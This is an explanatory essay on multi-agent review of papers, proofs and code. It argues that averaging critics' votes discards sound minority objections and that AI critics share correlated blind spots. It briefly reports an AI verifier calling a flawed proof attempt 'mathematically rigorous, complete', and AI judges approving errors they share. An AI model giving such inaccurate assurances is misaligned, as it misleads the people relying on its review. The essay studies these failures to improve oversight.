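# Designing multi-agent review processes that surface and settle disputed claims

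## What a review must deliver, and what averaging can and cannot do

A reviewer's task is to find what is wrong with a piece of work, such as a scientific paper, a mathematical proof, a change to a computer program or an argument that a system is safe to use. Journal referees and software teams have long done this, and AI models now do it too, often several at once and sometimes alongside people. When there are several reviewers, they often disagree, so the process needs a way to reach a decision from their conflicting judgments.

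Suppose nine critics read a derivation. Eight approve it and score it 9 out of 10. The ninth gives it 2 and points to a line where the author has rewritten a − (b − c) as a − b − c. The average score is 8.2 and the vote is eight to one in favour, but the derivation is wrong. Anyone can confirm the error in a few seconds by setting a = 5, b = 3 and c = 1, which makes the first expression equal 3 and the second equal 1.

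The rewritten line on page four is a *claim*, a single statement in the work that can be true or false. Each of the nine readers is a *critic*, an AI model or a person assigned to find faults. The ninth critic has raised an *objection*, a stated reason for thinking a claim false or unsupported. It is a *minority objection* because fewer than half of the critics hold it. The *adjudicator*, which much of the literature calls a judge, decides whether the objection stands, and can be a model, a person or a fixed rule.

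A review has two separate jobs. *Surfacing* means putting the critics' objections on the record. *Settling* means deciding each objection on its evidence and recording the result. In the example, surfacing worked, since the sign error was recorded with a page number. Settling failed because the process used *averaging*, which combines verdicts or scores without examining the reasons behind them. Majority voting and mean scores are both averaging in this sense.

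A more reliable ninth critic would not have changed the result. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) proves that, on a panel with an odd number of voters, replacing one vote can change the majority verdict only when the margin is a single vote. Here the vote was eight to one, a margin of seven. Even if the ninth critic had done the calculation or produced a computer-checked refutation, the majority would still have been in favour.

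Small errors of this kind do invalidate real results. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal AI model and withdrew three within a day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), one sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

### The case for counting votes

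A serious argument for averaging goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. His jury theorem concerns a group that decides by majority vote between two options, one of them correct. It assumes that the voters are independent, so that one voter's being right or wrong carries no information about whether another is, and competent, so that each has the same probability, above one half, of being right. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises as the (odd) group grows and approaches certainty in the limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth, where more tosses show the bias more surely.

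The gains are large even for small groups. If nine independent voters are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 90% of the time. This is the probability that at least five of them are right, which is the sum, for k from 5 to 9, of C(9, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(9−k), where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of nine. The majority's accuracy is 78% with three such voters and 98% with 25. Nobody has to judge anyone else's reasoning to get these gains.

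A simple majority vote can be more accurate than an adjudicator who reads the reasons. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), three AI models from different vendors debated 1,754 benchmark questions. They ended up split two to one on 39.1% of the questions, and the dissenting model was right in only 25.5% of those splits. When another AI model read the debates and decided whether to overturn the majority, overall accuracy was lower than with the majority vote alone.

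A lone dissenter can also be wrong. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes AI verifiers (critics that only accept or reject) examining attempted proofs of an open mathematical problem. In three of twelve rounds, one verifier approved an attempt that another rejected, once calling it "mathematically rigorous, complete". The lone approver was wrong all three times. Any design that always sides with dissenters would have announced a false solution.

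So the case for averaging is good where its two assumptions hold. In review they tend to fail.

Critics' judgments are not independent because they have common causes. The Stanford entry lists shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and shared circumstances such as noise. It notes that even voters who never speak to each other are exposed to all of these, so secret ballots do not make their votes independent. AI critics also have much in common. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a majority of nine AI judges was right 72.0% of the time, while the theorem predicted about 94%.

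Failures of the competence assumption are harder to see. A critic may be right on 70% of all the lines it reads but on far less than half of those that contain a well-hidden mistake. On those lines, the theorem implies that adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Beyond Consensus*, where 14 AI models judged AI-written feedback on 366 faulty student programs. The judges typically recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Their overall accuracy still looked fine because only about 7.5% of the feedback items were invalid.

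Put that 25% into the formula. If nine critics each have a one-in-four chance of noticing a particular error, and notice it independently, then at least one of them will notice it 92% of the time. A majority will notice it 5% of the time. The panel has nearly always found the error, and the vote nearly always throws the finding away. (Real critics miss many of the same errors, so 92% is generous.)

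### Weighting critics by past accuracy

One repair is to give more accurate critics more weight. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) restates an exact formula for the weights, crediting Nitzan and Paroush. A critic who is right with probability p gets the weight log(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds of being right, and the side with the larger total weight wins. In natural logarithms, a critic who is right 50% of the time gets a weight of 0, one at 70% gets 0.85 and one at 90% gets 2.20, so the 90% critic outweighs two critics at 70% but not three. If critics err independently and the two answers are equally likely beforehand, no other rule that works from the votes alone makes fewer mistakes. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to questions with more than two possible answers and shows that plain majority is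 the best rule when all the critics are equally accurate.

Weighting critics by accuracy does little to help a minority objection. To outweigh eight critics who are right 70% of the time, the ninth would need to be right 99.9% of the time. The obvious way to estimate the weights is from the share of past questions each critic got right, but this requires someone to have already established the right answers. If the record is short, a critic who is right on three tests out of three has an estimated accuracy of 100% and therefore infinite weight. For such cases Berend and Kontorovich analyse a more cautious weight, the estimated accuracy minus one half, but it cannot take proper advantage of a single outstanding expert.

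A single accuracy figure per critic doesn't show the gap that Jain and colleagues found between how often critics approve sound work and how often they reject faulty work. If critics approve 96% of sound work but reject only 25% of faulty work, an approval is weak evidence because they also approve 75% of faulty work. It multiplies the odds that the work is sound by 0.96/0.75, or 1.28, while a rejection divides those odds by 0.25/0.04, or 6.25. If the critics' errors are independent, eight approvals multiply the odds by about 7.2. After the one rejection, the odds are only about 15% higher than before anyone read the derivation.

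I think that is the most statistics can extract from the votes in the example, and it is a much better reading of them than "eight to one in favour". But it doesn't establish whether the sign on page four is wrong, because it relies on the critic's track record rather than a check of the page itself.

### The surprisingly popular rule

A more sophisticated rule can pick out a minority answer without respondents' track records. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) ask each respondent for an answer and a prediction of how other people will answer. The rule selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

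Their example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because they know it is a large, historic city. A minority know that the capital is Harrisburg. Asking people how confident they are does not help, because both groups are about equally sure. But those who know about Harrisburg expect most others to get it wrong, while those who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree.

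An example with two possible worlds shows how the rule works. In the world where Philadelphia is not the capital, 60% of people say yes, and in the world where it is, 90% do. Everybody knows these percentages but not which world they are in, and both worlds are equally likely at the start. A person inclined to say yes treats that inclination as evidence and puts the probability of the 90% world at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6. They therefore predict a yes vote of 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78%. A person inclined to say no puts the probability of the 90% world at 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2 and predicts a yes vote of 66%. In the actual world, 60% say yes and 40% say no, so the average prediction for the yes vote is 0.6 × 78% + 0.4 × 66%, or about 73%. That leaves a predicted no vote of 27%. Because no actually gets 40%, more than predicted, the rule correctly selects it against the majority.

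Across 490 questions on state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and artwork prices, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting, with reductions of 48% on state capitals and 14% on general knowledge. The artworks show the problem with majority voting particularly clearly. An average art professional had a 30% chance of pricing a $100,000 piece above $30,000, yet the majority of the professional panel did so only 10% of the time. Each professional leaned towards a low price because they knew that expensive pieces are rare, and majority voting counted this shared reason once for each of them.

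The rule might catch the sign error, depending on what the critics guess about each other. If the eight approving critics each predict 95% approval and the objector predicts 80%, the average prediction is 93%. Actual approval is 89%, so "faulty" is surprisingly popular and wins. But if the eight expect an occasional unfounded objection and predict 85%, the average drops to 84% and "sound" wins. The theoretical guarantee applies to large crowds, and Prelec and colleagues state that the rule can do no better than the evidence its respondents hold.

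The rule may also help less with AI panels. Ai and colleagues analysed a version that infers each model's expectations from how the models' answers have correlated in the past. Under their assumptions, plain voting gives the correct answer an expected lead at least as large as this version does. They attribute this to the rule's reliance on a systematic bias that is weaker among AI models than in human crowds.

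### Where averaging suits the task

Averaging works best on forecasts. Whether a bill will pass by June depends on many considerations, none of them decisive, and each forecaster knows a different part of them. The benefit follows from an identity that *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) takes from the theory of model ensembles. If error is the squared distance from the truth, the error of the average forecast equals the forecasters' average error minus the variance of their forecasts. Variance is never negative, so the average forecast never has a larger error than the forecasters have on average. Suppose two forecasters give 60% and 90% to an event that then happens. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085. The mean forecast of 75% has an error of 0.0625, which is lower by 0.0225, the variance of the two forecasts.

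Averaging can still do worse than the best member, though the evidence is mixed. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared 70 AI forecasters in 16 groups. In 11 of the groups, at least one pair of weaker forecasters, combined with weights learned from earlier questions, matched or beat the strongest single forecaster. Adding more models did not reliably help. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), where people and AI models forecast how new ventures would fare, every simple average or vote tested fell short of the best single model. The result therefore depends on how members are weighted and whether weak ones are excluded.

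Averaging can also be tolerable for overall ratings, such as how clear a paper is or how good a batch of outputs is, even when it is nearly useless for finding individual faults. Jain and colleagues used the votes of 14 judges to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid. After some repair of missing data, the majority verdicts gave that share to within 4.8 percentage points, but the same verdicts caught only 19.2% of the invalid items.

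A claim in a derivation differs from a forecast. If the claim is that a formula holds for all values of a, b and c, one sound counterexample refutes it, such as a set of values for which the two sides equal 3 and 1. Eight approvals do not offset that counterexample, however carefully the critics looked, because an approval mostly means that a critic found no error.

Counting votes also works poorly when a fault could be anywhere in the work. Condorcet's setting has two options, but a forty-line proof can go wrong in forty places. *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) makes the general point that votes scatter when there are many possible answers, so no answer gets a majority. Suppose five critics review a work that rests on three claims. One critic objects only to the first claim, another only to the second, a third only to the third, and the last two object to nothing. Each claim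 passes by four votes to one, yet three of the five critics think the work is faulty. Whether the work passes depends on whether the organiser holds a vote on each claim or on the whole work, and neither vote involves examining the three objections.

### How an objection can end

After examining an objection, an adjudicator can record it as *upheld*, *refuted* or *unresolved*. *Upheld* means the claim is false or lacks support as it stands. *Refuted* means this reason for doubting the claim fails, though another objection to the same claim may still succeed. *Unresolved* means the evidence doesn't decide the matter.

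Panels that vote tend to lose the third outcome. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined AI judges checking factual claims on which the evidence conflicted, with instructions that allowed them to report the conflict. In 27 cases, a three-judge panel still chose one side. All three judges made the same mistake in 14 of these cases. In the other 13, one judge flagged the conflict but was outvoted by the other two.

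A review reaches *wrong closure* when it dismisses a sound objection, as the vote did with the sign error, or upholds a mistaken one. In the second case, a correct proof is discarded or an author changes a line that was right. Making one error rarer usually makes the other more common, and their relative frequency depends heavily on the critics.

In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) rejected a competition proof if any one of several AI checks reported a flaw, instead of taking a majority vote. Adding checks steadily improved the results, whereas adding votes to a majority did almost nothing. They then read proofs that this rule had rejected but human graders had marked correct. For OpenAI's GPT-5, 9 of 20 such rejections pointed to critical errors that the graders had missed, 9 pointed to minor slips, and 2 were nonsense. For a small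 open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of the 20 were nonsense. With that model as a critic, a rule that protects every lone objection would mostly protect misreadings, unless somebody checks each objection.

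## Choosing critics who do not share the same blind spots

When an adjudicator checks objections one by one, a fault that every critic misses goes unexamined. Adding critics helps little if they miss the same faults as the existing ones.

Suppose an editor sends a proof to two referees who learned the same lemma from the same lecture notes. The notes leave out a condition, and without it the proof fails. Both referees approve the proof because neither knows about the condition, so the second report adds no evidence on this step beyond the first.

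### The effective number of critics

A formula from survey statistics measures how much a panel loses in this way. Guneet Kohli applies it to AI judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* and credits it to Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook on sampling.

Give each critic a 1 for every item it gets wrong and a 0 for every item it gets right. Suppose each critic's scores have the same variance, v, and any two critics' scores have correlation r. If r is 0, one critic's errors carry no information about another's. If r is 1, they err on exactly the same items. The variance of the average of k scores is the sum of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, divided by k²:

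(kv + k(k − 1)rv) / k² = v(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

For n independent critics, the variance of the average is v / n. The *effective number of critics* is the n that makes the two variances equal:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Kohli's nine judges had a mean correlation (r) of 0.391, so their effective number is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18. As the panel grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, or about 2.6. Five judges like these are equivalent to nearly two independent ones, and a hundred would be equivalent to about 2.5.

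The formula treats all pairs as equally correlated, but the correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. A second calculation without this assumption gave 2.16, so the assumption seems to matter little here.

### What happened when all nine judges agreed

The judges came from seven model families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and Qwen. Each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli treated the most common answer among 100 human annotators as correct.

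All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. All nine gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong 9.1% of the time, or about one time in eleven. A unanimous panel of independent judges with the same accuracy would be wrong about one time in five thousand.

Better ways of combining the votes did little to close the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. Weighting judges by their past accuracy added only 0.2 percentage points to the plain majority's 72.0%. A method that infers each judge's typical mistakes from the votes lowered accuracy to 70.7%. Across this and three other sets of 1,000 items, neither method closed more than 11% of the gap. A third method, which takes the correlations into account when setting the weights, closed 21% on one set but did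 worse than a plain majority on another. The scope for improvement is limited because no set of weights can produce the right answer on the 51 items that every judge got wrong.

The best single judge beat the panel on three of the four sets, in one case by 84.2% to 77.7%. This shows how little the other eight judges contributed, but it doesn't justify relying on one model, because finding the best judge requires an answer key. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) got a similar result with small models in *SLMJURY*, where three-judge juries added only 0.06 percentage points once accuracy was near 89%.

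Some of the correlation between critics' errors comes from the items, because even critics with nothing else in common tend to get hard questions wrong. Kohli estimated that difficulty accounted for only about 7% of the accuracy gap on the main set. Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Across 27,842 items, the median agreement between models was 0.498, but adjusting for difficulty left a residual correlation of about zero.

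The two studies define difficulty differently, which may explain much of their disagreement. Kohli measured it by how much human annotators disagreed. Zinner's statistical model estimates it from the AI models' own answers, so a question that people find easy but every AI model gets wrong counts as hard. Such questions are the problem for anyone assembling a panel of AI critics, whether or not they are classed as hard.

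### More accurate models share more errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that models' errors become more correlated as the models improve. The study compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on a second leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

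They then estimated that, on the first leaderboard, having the same developer raised a pair's agreement on errors by 2.2 percentage points, while higher accuracy raised it far more. By their estimates, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average give the same wrong answer on about 74% of the questions both get wrong. Models from different companies can also make the same errors. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between them.

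It doesn't follow that a review should use weaker critics. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write down the probability that two critics both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation r, it is

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))

Two critics who each accept 20% of false claims, with a correlation of 0.26 between their errors, together let through 0.04 + 0.26 × 0.16, or 8.2%. Two better critics who each accept 10%, with a correlation of 0.50, let through 0.01 + 0.50 × 0.09, or 5.5%. The second pair is the better choice even though its effective number is lower (1.33 against 1.59). The effective number is useful for judging how far to trust agreement, but an organiser who simply maximised it could end up with critics who make many errors, even if they make different ones.

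### Finding a fault takes only one critic

The effective number describes an average, such as a vote or a mean score. A single critic can put a fault on record, so the relevant measure for surfacing faults is the share that at least one critic finds.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40% of the faults in a work are invisible to every critic, and each critic independently finds half of the rest. One critic finds 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%, of the faults. Five critics find 0.6 × (1 − 0.5⁵), or 58%. If no faults were invisible and five critics each independently found 30%, together they would find 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%.

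If the five critics in the first case vote and keep only objections that a majority holds, their detection rate falls back to 30%. A majority of five notices a visible fault exactly half the time, the same as one critic working alone.

The correlation between critics is not enough to predict coverage. Imagine a third kind of work in which no fault is invisible but 60% are subtle. A critic finds each subtle fault with probability 0.1 and each of the others with probability 0.6, so one critic again finds 30% of the faults on average. The correlation between two critics is 0.29, as it was with the invisible faults, so the effective numbers are also the same. But the value of a large panel is very different, as this table shows. All its numbers are calculated from the invented rates above.

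| Critics | Independent critics, all faults alike | 40% of faults invisible | 60% of faults subtle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 45% | 45% |
| 5 | 83% | 58% | 64% |
| 9 | 96% | 60% | 77% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 60% | 93% |

More critics of the same kind will eventually find subtle faults, but only a different kind of critic will find faults that are invisible to the first kind. Results from two critics cannot distinguish these cases, since both give 45%. This is one reason to be careful when using the overlap between critics to estimate how many faults remain undiscovered. Adding critics also produces more mistaken objections, which somebody has to check.

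### Eight AI reviewers and 1,404 papers

In practice, the size of the invisible share depends on the work and the critics. The best recent evidence on scientific papers comes from *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Mueller and colleagues, 2026). The study ran panels of up to eight AI models from different families on 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences and compared the results with the human reviews on record.

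Each model's scores agreed with human reviewers' scores as closely as other humans' scores did. But the pooled reviews of all eight models missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers raised. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as the humans', and the eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers would.

The researchers tried six remedies, including a more diverse set of models, prompts that pointed out missed weaknesses, and instructions that discouraged conformity. None both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores. That test is demanding and concerns scoring, so a remedy could fail it and still help a panel surface more faults, which is what a process that examines each objection needs. Mueller and colleagues consider current AI reviews useful for surfacing concerns but warn against leaving the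 scoring to them.

The AI reviewers' blind spots also carried over to adjudication. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026), all nine AI adjudicators disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read human reviews. The comparison somewhat favours the human reviews, because the conferences had based their decisions on them.

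The figure for missed weaknesses needs similar caution. The study's main measure of omissions gives no credit for concerns that only the AI models raised, and a human reviewer's complaint is not always a real fault. The 33% to 47% is therefore the share of human concerns that an organiser would lose by replacing the people with eight models, which is not quite the same as the invisible share in the invented example.

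### Why a single AI review can still be better

Six weeks earlier, King and Worthington (2026) had published what looks like the opposite result in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*. They used 134 unusually high-quality human reviews of 124 papers, all from a Harvard service that pays outside experts to review drafts before submission. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 wrote two reviews of each paper, one from the same instructions and one with a purpose-built prompt and web search. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then compared the AI and human reviews.

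King and Worthington report that the AI review ranked above the human review in 87% to 100% of pairs, both overall and in every area they assessed. The AI reviews contained incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate and cited no fabricated sources. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, notes that the advantage remained when the researchers rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style, which addresses the concern that an AI judge might favour AI prose. Three former journal editors, who did not know that one review in each pair came from a model, preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments.

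These findings are compatible because King and Worthington compared one review with another, while Mueller and colleagues measured what a set of reviews covers. Critics who are better individually can still form a worse panel. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each human critic finds only 20% of faults but errs independently of other humans, while each AI critic finds 30% but, as before, all of them miss the same 40% of faults. Three AI critics together find 53% of faults, compared with 49% for three humans. With four of each, the humans lead by 59% to 56%, and with five, by 67% to 58%.

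Comparing reviews in pairs also isn't a good way to detect omissions. A judge can see what each review raises but will rarely notice a fault that neither mentions, and the judge may have the same blind spot as the AI reviewer. King and Worthington say they did not measure the collective consequences of switching to AI reviewing.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists judge whether 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals were correct, important and supported by enough evidence. On a combined measure, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, against 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. But pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of the criticisms they raised, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers.

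Earlier comparisons of AI and human reviews had also conflicted, perhaps for the same reason. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) describes two of them. For 119 papers submitted to *BMJ Open*, ChatGPT's comments were less detailed and less varied than those of the human reviewers. For 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. The first study compared detail and variety while the second used ratings of quality, but the studies also differed in their models and journals.

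### Different model families

Using models from several developers is the easiest way to diversify a panel, but the evidence that it helps is weaker than one would expect. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven model families, the effective number of judges fell from 2.18 to 1.93. The three most correlated pairs were all between judges from different families, and Claude and Gemini were the most correlated pair. Zinner grouped models by which questions they failed and found that the groups hardly matched the developers.

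Gorbett and colleagues show that making critics' errors less correlated may do little to reduce the mistakes they share. They tested 15 open models from five families, reading each model's verdict on a claim from its internal activations. Pairing models across families lowered the correlation of errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with a different way of reading the activations. The rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so testing particular pairs on work with known faults seems much more useful than choosing them by developer.

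Gorbett and colleagues also offer a partial test that needs no answer key. It involves asking each critic separately whether sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and whether it is larger. If both critics accept both statements, they must share an error. The test cannot detect a shared error when both accept the false statement and reject the true one, so a clean result is only weak evidence that their blind spots differ.

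When an AI model wrote the work, there is a stronger reason to use a critic from a different model family. Kim, Garg and colleagues had models judge other models' answers and found that each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. The effect was often larger for models from the judge's own developer. A critic that shares the author's mistakes will tend to approve them, and adding more copies of that critic to the panel does not fix this.

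### Different information and tools

Changing how a critic phrases its answer does little. Kohli reworded the instructions, reversed the order of the options and made the models' output more random, but the effective number stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

Giving a critic different material to examine is more promising, because it can reveal faults that would otherwise stay hidden. One AI reviewer in the study by Kim, Yoon and colleagues examined a chemistry paper whose method repeatedly solves a matrix equation. It read the submitted source code, found no safeguard against matrices for which the calculation breaks down, and confirmed the failure by running the code on one. A reviewer who had read only the manuscript could have suspected this problem but not demonstrated it.

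A critic can also learn from different evidence. *EchoReview* (2026) trained a reviewer on the passages in which later papers cite earlier ones, and the reviewer's criticisms covered different kinds of issues from those in human reviews. Citations are a sensible source of variety because people who try to build on a result run into problems that its referees did not.

The coverage calculation suggests how large the benefit could be. In the invented case with 40% of faults invisible, a sixth critic of the same kind raises coverage by about one percentage point. If the sixth critic instead has a tool that gives it an even chance of finding half of the invisible faults, it adds ten points from those faults alone.

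Few studies have directly tested whether giving models different evidence helps more than substituting another model. Zinner predicted that it would, but the prediction failed in both tests. A different source of information has to bear on the faults the panel is missing, and adding variety for its own sake may not ensure that.

### Assigned areas of the work

Critics that aren't told where to look concentrate on particular parts of a document. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) compared human and AI reviews of papers for ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Human reviewers drew a larger share of their criticisms from the first five pages than the AI models did. The AI models' criticisms peaked well into the appendix and continued past page 30, where human reviewers raised almost nothing. All 200 AI reviews in the sample criticised the appendix at least once. Adding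 more critics with the same reading habits will therefore repeat the checks on some pages and leave others barely examined.

The organiser can correct this by giving each critic something different to examine, such as the statistics, the definitions or the code. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) gives some support for this. It compared AI reviews of 20 computer-architecture papers with human comments and examined the 111 human comments that the AI reviewers had missed. In 92 cases (83%), no AI reviewer on the panel covered that angle. In the other 19, a suitable reviewer had read the draft and raised nothing. Most of the misses were therefore failures of assignment, which are easy to fix, although only six of the 111 comments were major.

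Assigning critics to separate areas makes them more likely to miss faults. If five critics each take one-fifth of the work, every page is read only once, and a critic with an even chance of spotting each visible fault will miss half of them. Two critics per area would find three-quarters. At least one critic should still read the whole work, because some faults lie between areas, such as a symbol that means one thing in the definitions and another in the proof.

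### Human critics

At least for scientific papers, human reviewers are the source of different objections with the strongest evidence behind it. Human reviewers overlap little with one another, and Kim, Yoon and colleagues also identified 16 recurring weaknesses in the AI reviews that the human reviews did not share. The models often misjudged a subfield's conventions, lost track of content across long papers and multiple files, or treated minor issues as serious. A specialist is particularly useful for checking how conventions are applied, because a critic that does not know them cannot easily tell when it has misapplied them.

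Human panels also benefit from adding an AI critic. About 26% of the points that the AI reviewers raised had no counterpart in any human review. On a separate measure of coverage, one AI reviewer recovered 27.1% of a given human's criticisms, about the same as the 25.8% that a second human recovered. So adding one AI critic to a human panel gives about as much coverage as adding another person, and it brings objections that the people would not have raised. The case for adding a fourth or fifth AI critic is much weaker.

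Kohli estimates that panels of human annotators have an effective number between 4.0 and 5.8, about twice that of the AI judges. This estimate is probably too high, for two reasons. Kohli draws ten labels at random from the pool of 100 for each item, which removes the effect of any habits that particular people carry from one item to the next. Kohli also scores the annotators against their own majority.

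Human critics keep this advantage only if they form their own objections. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) found that reviews of the same paper have become less independent in both their criticisms and their wording. The overlap also rose between reviews that an AI-text detector did not flag. It is still unclear how much of this comes from reviewers consulting AI models, but an organiser who pays for a human critic to widen the panel should at least ask for the critic's objections before any model has supplied a list.

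## Drawing out objections and keeping them from being talked away

Even a well-chosen panel can lose a sound objection before anyone checks it. The critic who noticed the fault may see that everyone else approves and keep quiet, or may speak up and then back down. An organiser can prevent the first problem by collecting objections before the critics hear from each other. The second is harder to prevent because some objections are mistaken, and critics should drop those.

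### The blind first round

In a blind first round, critics work alone, and nobody sees anyone else's verdict until all the objections are on record. It can run in five steps:

1. The organiser freezes the work and gives every critic the same version, so that all the objections refer to the same text.
2. Each critic works out what a correct result would have to look like before reading the author's version.
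3. The critic reads the work and writes down each objection separately, with the claim it attacks, the reason for doubting that claim and the evidence.
4. A critic who finds nothing reports that, along with what it checked.
5. Once every critic has finished, the organiser locks the record and shows everyone the objections.

For the sign error in the opening example, the entry would give the line on page four, the reason (the sign of c is wrong) and the values a = 5, b = 3 and c = 1. A critic who writes only that the algebra on page four looks shaky may have noticed the same error, but gives the adjudicator much less to check.

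MARS, a review method for AI models, includes working out the right answer first. Qiu and Gill (2026) tested it alongside their own method in *Adversarial Review*. In their instructions for MARS, they warn against starting the reviewers one after another, because something from an earlier review could leak into a later one.

The organiser can reveal the objections without revealing how many critics approved, since an objector who sees the tally might back down. If a critic later withdraws an objection, the record should keep both the objection and the reason for withdrawing it.

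### Groups lose what only one member knows

The case for writing objections down before discussion rests partly on experiments with people. In the standard set-up, which psychologists call a *hidden profile*, the facts that every group member knows favour a poor option. The facts supporting the best option are scattered among the members, so the group can find it only by pooling what they know.

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, B and C had four of each, and the remaining facts about each candidate were neutral. In some groups, every member read everything. In the others, each member read all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, neither of which the other members saw. Together, the members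 of these groups still had A's full profile, and the researchers had warned them that they might not all have the same information.

When every member had read all the information, 83% of 18 groups chose candidate A. When A's good points were divided among the members, only 18% of 38 groups did. Discussion did not help these groups, as between 21% and 25% of their members favoured A beforehand and between 17% and 20% did afterwards. Across the whole experiment, 25 groups began with three members favouring one candidate and one favouring another, and none of them chose the lone member's candidate.

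Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose each of four members has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that all four know will come up 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), while a fact that only one knows will come up 30% of the time. Stasser and Titus add that people tend to mention facts that support what they already prefer. *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998) found that groups of three also spent more of their discussion on shared facts, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

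A critic often objects because of information the rest of the group does not have. If the critic writes it down in the first round, it reaches the group even if the critic would not have raised it in conversation. *Listing and Structuring of Discussion Content* gives some direct support for written lists. It found that people were more likely to identify the best and worst options if they listed and organised all the information.

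Disagreement at the start also helps. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) asked people which of four candidates they preferred as an airline pilot, used their answers to form 135 groups of three, and had each group choose a candidate.

| Situation before discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All three prefer the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
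| Members disagree, and nobody is right | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagree, and one is right | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Everyone has all the information | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for unanimous groups, and brought up 71% of the available information rather than 54%. Members of one unanimous group mentioned no facts and stopped once they found that their preferences matched. Even mistaken dissent seems useful in a human group, because it makes people go back to the evidence.

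A lone member who was right often prevailed here, which never happened in the earlier experiment. One likely reason is that Schulz-Hardt and colleagues told the groups that one candidate was clearly the best and offered them a chance of a prize for finding that candidate. Students choosing a president may have treated the choice as a matter of taste. Reviewing a proof is more like the pilot task, which is encouraging. But only 62% of the groups with a member who was right from the start chose correctly, and that figure needs some caution because the researchers could not fully randomise which groups had such a member.

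### Devil's advocates and real dissenters

If nobody objects, an organiser can appoint someone to argue against the work. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has tested whether such a devil's advocate has the same effect as a person who really disagrees.

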